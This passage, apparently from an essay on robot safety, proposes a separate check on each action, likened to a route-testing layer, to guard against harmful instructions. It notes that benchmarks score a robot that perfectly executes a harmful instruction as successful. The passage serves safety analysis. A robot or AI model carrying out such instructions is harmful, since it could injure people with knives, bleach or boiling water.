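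A separate check on each action, like the layer that tests Waymo's planned routes, would help against both kinds of instruction. Such a check is easier to write for a car, whose main rule is not to hit anything, than for a household robot that has to use knives, bleach and boiling water every day. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this risk, because a robot that carried out a harmful instruction perfectly would be scored as successful.
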